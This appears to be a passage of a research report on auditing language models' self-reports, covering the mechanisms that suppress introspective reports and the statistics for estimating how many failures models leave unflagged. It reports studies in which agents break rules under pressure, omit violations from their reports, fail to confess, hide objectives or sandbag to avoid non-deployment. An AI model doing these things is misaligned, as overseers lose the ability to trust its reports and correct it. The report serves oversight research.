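| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance present, model answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, with gate heads switched off | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
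| No disturbance, model names a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same, with gate heads switched on | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

One or two other heads in a later layer carry information about where the disturbance is. When the researchers turned off the gate heads and supplied these later heads with outputs from a disturbed run, the models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials, even though the location information was available.

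The gate heads also respond to some concepts more than others. Concepts that a model located accurately changed the heads' inputs only 8–22% more than concepts it located poorly, but those changes were a 20–80% better match for the patterns the heads respond to. Planting random patterns of the same strength produced hardly any more reports than planting nothing. So even a strong state can go unreported because it is a poor match for a few components.

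The researchers chose these heads for their effect, though random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect. They tested only models of up to 12 billion parameters, with a fixed list of allowed answers, and they don't know whether the same heads affect free conversation. They report that Macar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. In that account, some internal features produce "no" by default, and evidence of a planted concept suppresses them.

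If "no" is the default, a model may answer "no" even when its activations favour "yes". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (*Latent Introspection*, 2026). They injected a concept while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to its intermediate layers, to see what it would have answered at each point. When a concept had been injected, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

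In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using only the trials in which a model coherently denied detecting the concept they had planted. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials with nothing planted, and it fell again in late layers. Planting a concept lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is plainly "no", so it didn't simply push the models towards "yes".

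This evidence has weaknesses. A ratio 1,000 times higher than normal can still mean that "no" is more likely than "yes" if the normal ratio is tiny. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers, so the readings at layer 60 of 64 are probably sounder than those from the middle of a model. When Lederman and Mahowald asked models whether another model had received an injected thought, at many layers the models said "yes" as often as when asked about themselves. Some of the hidden "yes" may therefore be a reaction to this kind of question. Still, a "no" from these models is poor evidence that the state was absent.

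Changing the prompt can bring some of the hidden signal into a model's answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might detect planted concepts, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with a planted concept and to only 0.8% without one. If half of all trials contained a planted concept, about 60% of the "yes" answers would be right without the document and 98% with it. So the document made this model's "yes" answers both more frequent and more reliable. But in Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced average accuracy on trials with and without a planted concept from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

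A model can also detect a state but describe it wrongly. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen3-235B correctly detected a planted concept but named the wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Even excluding "apple", its wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the planted concepts. An auditor's list of the concepts the model reported would therefore be a poor guide to those that had been planted.

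### What asking does to a state

Introspection can produce the very experience it is meant to check for. Philosophers call this the refrigerator-light problem, because someone who could check the light only by opening the door might conclude that it is never off. Similarly, if someone asks whether you can feel your shoes, you can, but that doesn't tell you whether you felt them a moment earlier, because the question directed your attention to your feet. William James made a similar point in 1890, when he compared some kinds of introspection to trying to turn up a gas lamp quickly enough to see what the darkness looks like.

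Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar in Claude. To continue a text with lines of even length, a model has to track how many characters each line contains. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the number directions didn't change where it broke the line. When they asked Claude how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered "46". The same swap then changed its answer to "65".

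The model used the count throughout, but the count became available for report only when the task called for it. An auditor who asked about it would get a reasonable answer, find the number in the J-space, and perhaps wrongly conclude that it had been available all along. Mentioning a concept can also bring it into the J-space. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept sometimes appeared there, although it almost never did when they gave no instruction. A question such as "Are you anxious?" might bring anxiety into the J-space in the same way.

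Researchers can use probes to measure a model's internal states before asking the model about them. Martorell and Bianchi did this in *Don't Ask* and showed that asking a model to rate a state shifts that state. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the effect is not specific to questions about feelings. Any new text seems to shift these activations.

The ratings were also not very specific to the state in question. The models' ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity tended to rise and fall together (average correlation 0.23), while the probe readings of those states before the question did not (−0.10). The models' ratings of themselves were associated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). A model that gives itself a high score for happiness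 may mostly be responding to a cheerful conversation.

The disturbance was somewhat smaller in larger models, but their ratings still barely tracked the state before the question. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers used only one wording for each state. The probe reading after the question may also partly reflect the number the model is about to give, because both come from the same computation. That would make the ratings look more accurate than they are.

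An earlier version of the paper, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, was much more favourable, describing numerical self-reports as a viable tool for tracking a model's emotional states. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the probe reading accounted for 12% to 54% of the variation in the ratings, and in one with 8 billion it accounted for up to about 93%. The later version covers more models and also examines the effect of the question itself. It concludes that nobody should use a self-report to measure a state without first showing that it tracks the state as it was before the question. Auditors who rely on the earlier figures would be too optimistic.

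Asking people about their feelings also changes their physical reactions to emotional situations, according to a 2013 study by Kassam and Mendes that Martorell and Bianchi cite.

### Which states each stage favours

The last two stages, checking and analysis, also filter cases. Auditors can check only the states for which they have a reference reading, and researchers then exclude some of the cases they could have checked. Zou and colleagues screened each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 words whose planted patterns it located best, so their accuracy figures apply to those words. Lederman and Mahowald excluded garbled and off-topic replies, which became more common as they planted concepts more strongly. Both choices were reasonable for studying how detection works, but a general claim about accuracy would have to cover the excluded cases.

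The table gives the likely effect of each stage on an audit that generalises from checked cases to all the states that occur.

| Stage | States it favours | Effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| State occurs | States that test prompts provoke, such as suspicion of a test | Unknown |
| Available for report | Concepts close to a single word that the model is using to reason or answer | Probably too high |
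| Put into words | States that match what a few attention heads respond to | Unknown |
| Asked about | States that the question names or brings into the J-space | Too high if auditors take the reading after the question |
| Can be checked | States that change the model's answers or that researchers can produce on demand | Unknown |
| Kept in the analysis | States the model reported well in screening, and those that left its replies coherent | Probably too high |

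Availability probably makes models look better at reporting their states than they are, because a model that can't draw on a state may invent something about it. The test prompts could make them look better or worse. A staged scenario contains clues that make its artificiality easy to report, but a complicated one may bring up more states than the J-space can hold. There is no evidence about accuracy for states that nobody can check.

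The effect of putting states into words is the hardest to judge. Auditors can't assume that unreported states are faint and therefore matter less, because gate heads select more for a good match than for strength, and a hidden "yes" can be strong in the layers just before the answer. If auditors persuaded a model to report more states, the extra reports might not be accurate, since the same document helped one model and misled another. Auditors would have to test this separately for each model, including on cases where it said "no".

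## Drawing a sample that includes the cases the model did not flag

Auditors can estimate how many states a model left out if they pick cases to check without regard to the model's flags, or if they let the flags affect the choice in a way they can correct for. This works only for states that have a reference reading.

### Planning the audit

The auditors should start by defining the target population more precisely than "the model's answers", for example as "the 10,000 answers that this version of the model gave to this set of questions". A sample of those 10,000 answers supports conclusions about them. Auditors who want to know about customers' conversations have to sample those instead, because customers may ask much easier questions.

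They then choose the unit they will count. In the example it is one question with its answer, but it could also be a whole conversation or, when a model works through a long task as an agent, a single moment in the task. The reports and the reference readings have to use the same unit. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models audited their own claims about users and a separate judge audited them too, but each split the text into claims differently. GPT-5.5's self-audits averaged about 34 claims per text, and the judge's averaged 12. Nobody could match the two sets of labels claim by claim, as a table like the one for the 10,000 questions requires.

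Cases from the same conversation also tend to resemble one another. Suppose auditors check ten moments in each of 20 conversations, and the correlation between moments in the same conversation is 0.3. Statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 moments give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, ran AI agents 13,968 times on tasks built from 97 office scenarios. To calculate margins of error, they resampled the 97 scenarios, not the individual runs.

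The sampling frame should list every case in the target population once, including awkward ones such as incomplete answers. Here it should have 10,000 entries, 500 of them flagged. A frame can easily be narrower than the claim it supports. In Unfinished-Bench, an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule, and Lee and colleagues compared runs with and without pressure to keep going until the task was done. Under pressure, agents broke a rule from an internal document in 1,016 runs. A judge model read a sample of such runs and found that in 87 of 98 (89%) the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. But the sample came only from tasks on which the agent broke the rule under pressure and followed it without pressure. The 89% may not hold for agents that broke the rule with or without pressure.

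Before drawing any cases, the auditors write down what counts as the state, what the pass mark is and which phrases count as a flag. It isn't obvious, for example, whether "I think it was 1852" is a flag. A narrow list of phrases tends to lower recall and a broad one tends to lower precision, so auditors who settle the list after drawing the cases can raise either figure.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows how much these decisions matter. Cooney and colleagues re-ran an earlier lie detector that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set its cut-off, it caught 73.2%. They also surveyed seven families of models trained to say false things, and found limited evidence that most of these models believed their statements were false. An auditor who tested whether such a model admits to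 lying might record an honest denial as a missed lie.

A computer draws the cases at random, and the auditors keep a record of the draw so that other people can check it. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (2026), for example, compared 150 of 442 interview excerpts with the original transcripts and kept the row numbers that a random number generator had picked.

The person applying the test should not know whether the model flagged the case. In the example, a checker may have to decide whether "about 1850" and "1852" are the same answer, and may be more likely to call them different after reading "I am unsure". The auditors can remove the hedging phrases and mix flagged and unflagged cases in random order. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two authors independently checked 690 test items against 12 criteria before seeing any model's results on them.

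When two people check the same cases, how closely they seem to agree depends on the measure. Suppose each calls 12 of 200 answers unstable. If they pick eight of the same answers, they agree on 96% of the 200, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is 0.65. If they pick only five of the same answers, they agree on 93%, but kappa falls to 0.38. *Knowledge After Collapse* gives raw agreement as well as kappa because kappa was unstable in its audit.

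### Checking 200 unflagged answers

Suppose the auditors draw 200 of the 9,500 unflagged answers at random, ask each question 20 times as before, and find that 12 are unstable. That is 6%, or about 570 of the 9,500, so they can now fill in the whole table.

| | Answers vary (state present) | Answers stable (state absent) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model said "I am unsure" | about 450 | about 50 | 500 |
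| Model did not say so | about 570 | about 8,930 | 9,500 |
| Total | about 1,020 | about 8,980 | 10,000 |

Recall is 450 / 1,020, or about 44%. The model is usually right when it flags an answer as unstable, but it does not flag more than half of its unstable answers.

This estimate is rough because 12 is a small number. The true share of unstable answers among the unflagged could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 10.2%, or about 330 to 970 answers. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 58%, even if exactly 450 of the flags are correct.

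The uncertainty about the 450 adds very little to this. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random sampling. For a count estimated from a random sample, it is *N* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *N* is the size of the group, *n* the number of cases checked and *p* the share found. This gives 500 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 15 cases for the flagged group and 9,500 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 160 cases for the unflagged group. Each answer the auditors check represents 5 answers in the flagged group and 47.5 in the unflagged group.

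If the auditors can afford 100 more checks, they should spend them on unflagged answers.

| Answers checked | Standard error, flagged group | Standard error, unflagged group | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged, 200 unflagged | 15 cases | 160 cases | 6.9 points |
| 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | 11 cases | 160 cases | 6.9 points |
| 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | 15 cases | 130 cases | 5.7 points |

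Checking more flagged cases would make the precision estimate more exact but would barely improve the recall estimate. Even checking 800 unflagged cases and finding 48 unstable would leave a range of 38% to 51% for recall.

Finding nothing would not prove that the model misses nothing. If *D* of *N* cases have a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of them is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

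where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. All 150 excerpts passed in *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics*, which used a version of this formula that allows for separate draws from five participants. For a single draw of 150 from 442, seven faulty excerpts would escape notice 5.4% of the time and eight 3.5% of the time, so a clean result rules out eight or more at the usual 95% standard. If the auditors had found no unstable answers among their 200, about 1.5% of the unflagged answers could still have been unstable. That is around 140 answers, so recall could have been as low as 76%.

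### Checking some cases more often than others

Drawing separately from the flagged and unflagged answers is a form of stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the frame into groups, sample each at random and scale each result up to the size of its group. If the auditors had instead drawn 300 answers from all 10,000 at once, they would have got about 15 flagged ones and estimated recall from about 31 unstable answers, with a standard error of about 9 points. They could also stratify by subject, which would guarantee some checks in every subject where "I am unsure" might mean something different.

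Most of the auditors' effort still goes on answers that turn out to be stable. They can do better if they have a quick, rough indicator of which answers are unstable, such as the probabilities the model gave to the words of its original answer. Suppose this indicator marks 760 of the 9,500 unflagged answers as doubtful. The auditors check 100 of these and 100 of the other 8,740, and find 64 unstable answers in the first sample and one in the second.

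They can't simply add these up, because a doubtful answer was much likelier to be chosen. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. Each case that has the state counts as 1/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the auditors would select it:

estimated total = sum of 1/*π* over the checked cases that have the state

Each unstable answer in the doubtful group counts as 7.6 cases, and the single unstable answer in the other group counts as 87.4. The total is about 574, which again gives a recall of 44%, but the standard error is about 94 cases instead of 160.

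A weakness of this design is that a few cases with large weights can shift the estimate. If the auditors had found no unstable answers in the larger group, they would have estimated recall at 48%, and if they had found two, at 40%. They still have to check that group, because the method gives an unbiased estimate only if every case has some chance of selection. Skipping the answers that look fine would assume that the quick reading never misses anything.

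Published figures from uneven samples need the same correction. Lee and colleagues' judge read at most ten pairs of runs for each combination of model and rule position, so the 89% underweights combinations with many such pairs. They accurately describe it as a share of the judged sample, but estimating the share across all the pairs would require weighting the results.

### Combining a quick reading with careful checks

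A quick reading can also improve the estimate after the auditors have drawn a plain random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this, which builds on older techniques from survey sampling. In its simplest form, it takes the average of the quick reading over all the cases and subtracts the quick reading's average error, measured on the cases that someone has checked carefully:

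estimate = average of *f* over all *N* cases − average of (*f* − *Y*) over the *n* checked cases

Here *f* is the quick reading and *Y* is the careful one, each 1 for an unstable answer and 0 for a stable one. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 √(var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + var(*f*)/*N*), where var is the variance.

In the example, the quick reading marks 760 of the 9,500 unflagged answers, or 8%. Suppose that in the random audit of 200 it marks 16 answers, including 11 of the 12 that are unstable. Its rate is then too high by 4 in 200, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting this from 8% gives 6%, or 570 answers, the same as before. But the standard error falls from 160 answers to about 119, because the remaining uncertainty is mainly about how often the two readings disagree, and they disagreed on only six of the 200. The range for recall narrows from 32–58% to about 36–57%.

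A poor quick reading can make matters worse. If it disagreed with the full test on 17 of the 200 answers, with 13 false alarms and four misses, the standard error would be about 196 cases, and the auditors would have done better to ignore it. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the quick reading an adjustable weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same formula to AI evaluation:

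estimate = λ × average of *f* over all cases + average of (*Y* − λ*f*) over the checked cases

This is the ordinary estimate from the careful checks when λ is 0 and the original method when λ is 1. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the quick reading is biased. In the bad case above, the best λ is about 0.35, which reduces the standard error to about 142, somewhat better than with no quick reading.

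This is worthwhile only if the quick reading takes very little computation. Asking all 9,500 questions three more times would take 28,500 answers. About 160 more full checks would narrow the range as much as the good reading did and take only 3,200 answers. The word probabilities take almost no extra computation if the auditors save them when the model first answers. For short factual questions, a company could also skip sampling and run the full test on all 10,000 answers, which takes 200,000 more answers. Sampling is most useful when each check takes a person's time or repeats a long task.

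The correction adjusts the quick reading to match the careful one, so any errors in the careful reading remain in the result. The checked cases must also be a random sample of the group being studied. Errors measured on flagged answers are weak evidence about unflagged ones, so correcting an audit that checked only flagged answers requires further assumptions.

### Interrupting at random moments

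In a list of questions, each question is an obvious unit to sample, but an agent that works for an hour may be uncertain at many moments and mention only a few. Psychologists who study inner experience have the same difficulty, because people who choose when to report will choose the moments they think are worth reporting.

Russell Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, developed a method called Descriptive Experience Sampling to deal with this. *Descriptive Experience Sampling* (Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge, 2010) describes how a person carries a beeper through an ordinary day and, when it sounds at a random moment, jots down what was in their experience. They collect about six such moments in a day, and an investigator interviews them about each one within 24 hours. They then repeat the process on other days.

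Other methods also use random signals but ask people fixed questions. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026), which describes an AI interviewer that Hurlburt helped to develop, warns that researchers who use fixed questions may only get back the structure they built into the questions. Open interviews avoid this, but they take so long that researchers have struggled to use them at scale.

The random beep determines which moments are sampled, but Hurlburt and Heavey (2004) say that using a beeper does not guarantee accurate reports. Hurlburt and Heavey (2002) measured how well observers agreed on five characteristics of individual moments, and found kappas from 0.52 to 0.92, with a median of 0.76. This shows that the observers classified the reports consistently, but they had no independent measure of the experience to check the reports against.

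Auditors can adapt the method to a model by picking a random point in its output and asking about its state there. Unlike psychologists, they can copy the conversation up to that point and question the copy, so the original carries on undisturbed. They can also read the activations before asking the question, as Martorell and Bianchi did.

A random draw over words or seconds will catch long-lasting states more often than brief ones. If one state lasts for 400 words and another for 40, the first is ten times as likely to be present at a random word. The audit therefore estimates the share of the model's output during which a kind of state is present, which may be quite different from that kind's share of all states. Auditors who want the second figure have to weight each sampled state by one over its duration, if they can measure the duration.

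In *v.3.x Random Interval Generator ("Beeper")*, Hurlburt says that a good interrupting signal should, among other things, be unambiguous and begin suddenly. A telephone ring is unsuitable because it doesn't only mean "notice your experience now". Similarly, a model could mistake a question for a new instruction if it arrives where the user normally writes. Lee and colleagues faced this problem when their software sent agents back to work after they had stopped. They began each message with a line saying that it did not come from the user, and explained the line to the agents in advance. The agent took such a message as the user's permission in only 4 of the 91 rule-breaking runs that the judge read. When the software sent only that line, the rate of rule-breaking did not change significantly in 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position. A clearly labelled interruption can therefore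 leave at least some behaviour largely unchanged.

### Failures that a model does not confess

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow every answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed them. Because the model reports after every answer, the researchers can count the cases it did not flag. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer. A confession describes what the model did, so it is easier to check against the transcript than a report of uncertainty.

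OpenAI sorted the results by whether the model had complied and whether it had confessed. Averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just the failures, so it could mean high or low recall depending on how often the model broke its instructions.

| Share of cases in which the model fails | Share of failures it does not confess | Recall |
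|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% | 91% |
| 20% | 22% | 78% |
| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 5% | 88% | 12% |

Because the tests were meant to provoke failures, the upper rows are probably closer to the truth, and OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports a similar-looking figure, but as a share of failures. Agents broke a rule by recommending an uncertified supplier in 6,743 trials, and in 4.0% of these they never mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning, which corresponds to a recall of 96%. The share of failures without a mention ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models and was not related to how often a model broke the rule.

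The provoked tests are less informative about ordinary use. OpenAI found that nearly all the unconfessed failures happened because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or had not noticed its mistake. If honest mistakes make up more of the failures in everyday use than in tests that tempt a model to cheat, recall would be lower in everyday use. Measuring it would take many checks. If a model fails in 1% of ordinary answers and confesses to 90% of those failures, auditors would have to check about 1,000 answers without confessions to find one failure. This is a good reason to provoke failures and to oversample answers that look suspicious on a quick reading.

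The tests also gave the model a reason to misbehave in its answer but little reason to hide it in the confession. Results can be far worse when a model has something to conceal. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) questioned models that were hiding an objective and used F1, which combines precision and recall, to score how well the questioning exposed it. The untrained model scored 0, and one trained to report on itself scored 0.98. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) likewise built its tests from settings in which models say things they believe to be false.

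In a follow-up, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. They sorted each confession into one of five categories:

- it said that the bad behaviour had made the model fail an objective
- it mentioned the behaviour somewhere else
- it said the model was unsure whether the behaviour had happened
- it did not mention the behaviour
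- it denied the behaviour

Training generally moved confessions towards the first category when the behaviour had occurred. It made little difference when the behaviour hadn't occurred, because the model was already mostly right in those cases.

The recall figure depends on which of these categories count as a confession. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), training seemed to make confessions worse, but when the researchers read these cases, most were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the score at which it would not be deployed. Barak and colleagues also warn that the fixed format may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, so even a recall of 100% would cover only the kinds of failure that the tests defined.

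Counting failures without reading the model's report avoids some of these difficulties. Lee and colleagues' software uses the logs and the final state of the server to check only whether an item that the agent should have left alone has changed. The agents' final reports often did not disclose the violation, but this could not affect the count. Lee and colleagues' scenarios force a choice between reaching the goal and following the rule, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary office work either.

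### Mistakes and how to spot them

Many audit errors leave some evidence in the data. The table shows how several of them would affect the running example, where true recall is about 44%.

| Mistake | Effect on the estimate | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the 65 unstable answers in the weighted audit as a plain 65 of 200 | Recall of 13% | The quick reading marks far more of the sample than of the full log |
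| Stopping early because the result looks good | Recall of 70% or more, if the auditors stop after finding at most one unstable answer in the first 50 | A sample smaller than the plan called for |
| Leaving out ten of the 200 answers because the checkers couldn't compare them | Recall could be anywhere from 30% to 44%, if the other 190 include all 12 unstable answers | Fewer results than cases drawn |
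| Using a test that wrongly calls 2% of stable answers unstable | About 180 false misses, and recall of 38% | Verdicts change when the auditors repeat the test |
| Treating many moments from one conversation as independent | A range that is too narrow | Most of the unstable cases come from a few conversations |
| Drawing from an incomplete log | Could go either way | The log does not contain 10,000 answers and 500 flags |

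Stopping early because the first checks found few unstable answers can make such answers seem rarer than they are. If 6% of the unflagged answers are unstable, there is a 19% chance that the first 50 checks will find no more than one. The auditors can avoid stopping early by fixing the number of checks in advance.

The test's errors distort the results more among the unflagged answers than among the flagged ones, because there are thousands of unflagged answers and nearly all of them are stable. If auditors repeat the test only on the 12 answers it classed as unstable, they will remove false alarms but never find any unstable answers it missed. They should repeat it on a random selection of the answers it classed as unstable and of those it classed as stable.

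In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate copies of the model Fable 5 reviewed the lead analyst's work. The lead had concluded from a partial reading that a control condition was clean. A reviewer scanned every turn and found that it was not, which led to a repair of the detector before the main experiment began. According to the paper, models from the same family may overlook the same things, particularly violations that understate something. GLM-5.2, a model from another family, therefore re-coded all 87 final answers that made strong claims, without seeing the earlier coding, to put a limit on how many cases the first pass had missed.

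## Estimating accuracy when only some cases were checked

A well-run audit draws its cases at random, but reviewers often receive evaluations whose cases were picked for other reasons. Staff may have looked into answers that customers complained about, or a developer may have tested whichever answers were quickest to test. Auditors can still estimate recall from such checks, but the quality of the estimate depends on what they know about how the cases were chosen.

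Medical researchers have long had the same problem. A blood test for PSA, a protein linked to prostate cancer, is cheap, but only a biopsy can confirm the disease. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so researchers learn little about cancer among the rest (Cronin and Vickers, 2008, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). The resulting error, called verification bias, arises when the chance of getting the definitive test depends on the result of the test under study. Machine-learning researchers call the problem "selective labels" (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

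Sometimes doctors can't check a negative result at all. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for secondary tumours in people with cancer of the oesophagus. Surgeons can take a sample from each hotspot on a scan, but if the scan is clear, there is nowhere to sample. Auditors can be in the same position. When a model reports a thought about elephants, they can look for elephants in its activations, but when it reports nothing, they have no particular concept to look for.

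### Correcting for verification bias

Suppose the auditors in the running example receive 300 finished checks. Of the 100 flagged answers tested, 90 were unstable, and of the 200 unflagged answers tested, 12 were unstable. These are the same numbers as in the random audit, but nobody recorded how these cases were picked.

Pooling the checks overstates the model's recall. The pooled data contain 102 unstable answers, of which the model flagged 90, so recall appears to be 88%. But the checkers tested one in five of the flagged answers and fewer than one in 47 of the unflagged ones, so the pooled data contain far too few of the model's misses.

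Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It starts from Bayes' theorem, which expresses recall in terms of quantities that the auditors can estimate:

recall = P(flag) × P(state | flag) / [P(flag) × P(state | flag) + P(no flag) × P(state | no flag)]

P(state | flag) is the probability that the state is present when the model has flagged it. In the log, 5% of answers have a flag. The state was present in 90% of the checked answers with a flag and 6% of the checked answers without one. Recall is therefore 0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.06) = 0.045 / 0.102, or 44%.

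| | Pooled checks | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 88% | 44% |
| False-positive rate | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Base rate | 34% | 10.2% |

Pooling doubles the estimated recall and makes the estimated false-positive rate nine times the true rate. Precision stays the same because it depends only on the flagged group.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the choice of cases to check did not depend on the true state. For example, an unstable unflagged answer must have been as likely to be checked as a stable unflagged one. Drawing cases at random from each group guarantees this, which is why inverse-probability weighting gives the same estimate in a random audit. If the cases were not drawn at random, the auditors have to justify the assumption.

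Evaluators who know what else influenced which answers were checked can apply the correction separately within each category. Suppose 6,500 of the unflagged answers are about history and 3,000 are about medicine. The checkers knew more history, so they tested 160 history answers and found 4 unstable, but tested only 40 medical answers and found 8 unstable. Scaling up within each subject gives about 163 + 600 = 763 missed answers. If there are still 450 correct flags, recall is 37%, not 44%.

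De Groot and colleagues advise researchers to report how the checked and unchecked cases differ on every recorded characteristic. This comparison can reveal selection bias but can't rule it out, because cases may have been chosen for a reason nobody recorded.

### When the true state influenced the choice

Customers are more likely to complain about answers that contradict each other, so checks based on complaints probably include too many unstable answers. A checker who skips long answers because they are hard to compare may include too few. In both cases, Begg and Greenes' assumption fails.

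The statistician Xiao-Hua Zhou extended the correction to cover this. His version uses a ratio *k*, which is how many times as likely the checkers were to test an unstable answer as a stable one. The auditors can't calculate *k* from the checks, so they try a range of values. In the example, 12 of the checked unflagged answers were unstable and 188 were stable. For each value of *k*, the estimated ratio of unstable to stable answers among the 9,500 unflagged answers is 12/188 divided by *k*.

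| *k* for unflagged answers | Unstable answers missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | about 1,530 | 23% |
| 1/2 | about 1,080 | 29% |
| 1 | 570 | 44% |
| 2 | about 290 | 60% |
| 3 | about 200 | 69% |

If the auditors think *k* is between 0.5 and 2, they can report recall of roughly 30% to 60%. Allowing the same uncertainty for the flagged answers widens the range only slightly, to 28–62%.

Medical data show how much the assumption can matter. In *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) reanalysed the records of 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 then had angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Doctors sent 30% of patients with a positive scan for angiography, but only 3.5% of those with a negative scan.

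Among the patients who had angiography, the scan found 195 of the 200 with the disease, a recall of 97.5%. Begg and Greenes' correction reduces this to 82%. A more complex model, which allows the disease itself to influence who had angiography, gives 71%. We can't tell from the records which corrected figure is right, because the two methods make different assumptions about patients who never had angiography.

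The scan's 82% also rests on only five missed patients, so its 95% range runs from 68% to 93%. Cronin and Vickers show how unstable such estimates can be, using a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers, then biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find five. The corrected recall is 57%. It would have been 77% if they had found two cancers among the 40, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

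The recall estimate in the running example is less sensitive to single answers, since one more or one fewer unstable answer among the 200 changes it by only about two percentage points. If the checkers had tested only 20 unflagged answers, the estimate would have been 100% with no unstable answers, 49% with one and 32% with two.

### When nobody checked the unflagged cases

If the checkers tested only flagged answers, they can't estimate P(state | no flag), which Begg and Greenes' formula needs. The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989 that researchers should first find out what the data imply without any assumption about the missing cases. In the example, recall could be anywhere from 450 / (450 + 9,500), or 4.5%, if all 9,500 unflagged answers are unstable, to 100% if they are all stable.

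The base rate lies between 4.5% and 99.5%. This range is 95 percentage points wide because 95% of the answers are in the unchecked group. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general rule that the range for a probability is as wide as the share of missing outcomes. The ranges for the base rate and recall both assume that 450 flags were correct. If the 100 checked flags were not a fair sample of the 500, the lower limit for recall drops to 0.9%.

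Such limits are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and abandoned them for this reason. More checks on flagged answers would not help, because, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, only a better type of data can solve this kind of problem. If the auditors make no assumption about how the checkers chose the 200 unflagged answers they checked, those checks show only that at least 12 unflagged answers are unstable and at least 188 are stable. This narrows the range for recall only to 4.6–97%.

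The limits become useful when the auditors add an assumption that most people would accept. Manski and Molinari (2020) did this in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested, so the share infected could have been almost anything. Because people generally needed symptoms or contact with an infected person to get a test, Manski and Molinari assumed that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people. This put the share infected between 0.1% and 51.7%.

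That range is still wide, but a similar calculation for Italy showed that at most 8.6% of infected people there had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

Auditors can use the same reasoning if they know the direction of the selection bias. If the checkers picked the 200 unflagged answers because they looked doubtful, probably no more than 6% of the other 9,300 are unstable, so the corrected recall of 44% is a lower limit, apart from sampling error. If the checkers avoided difficult answers, 44% is an upper limit.

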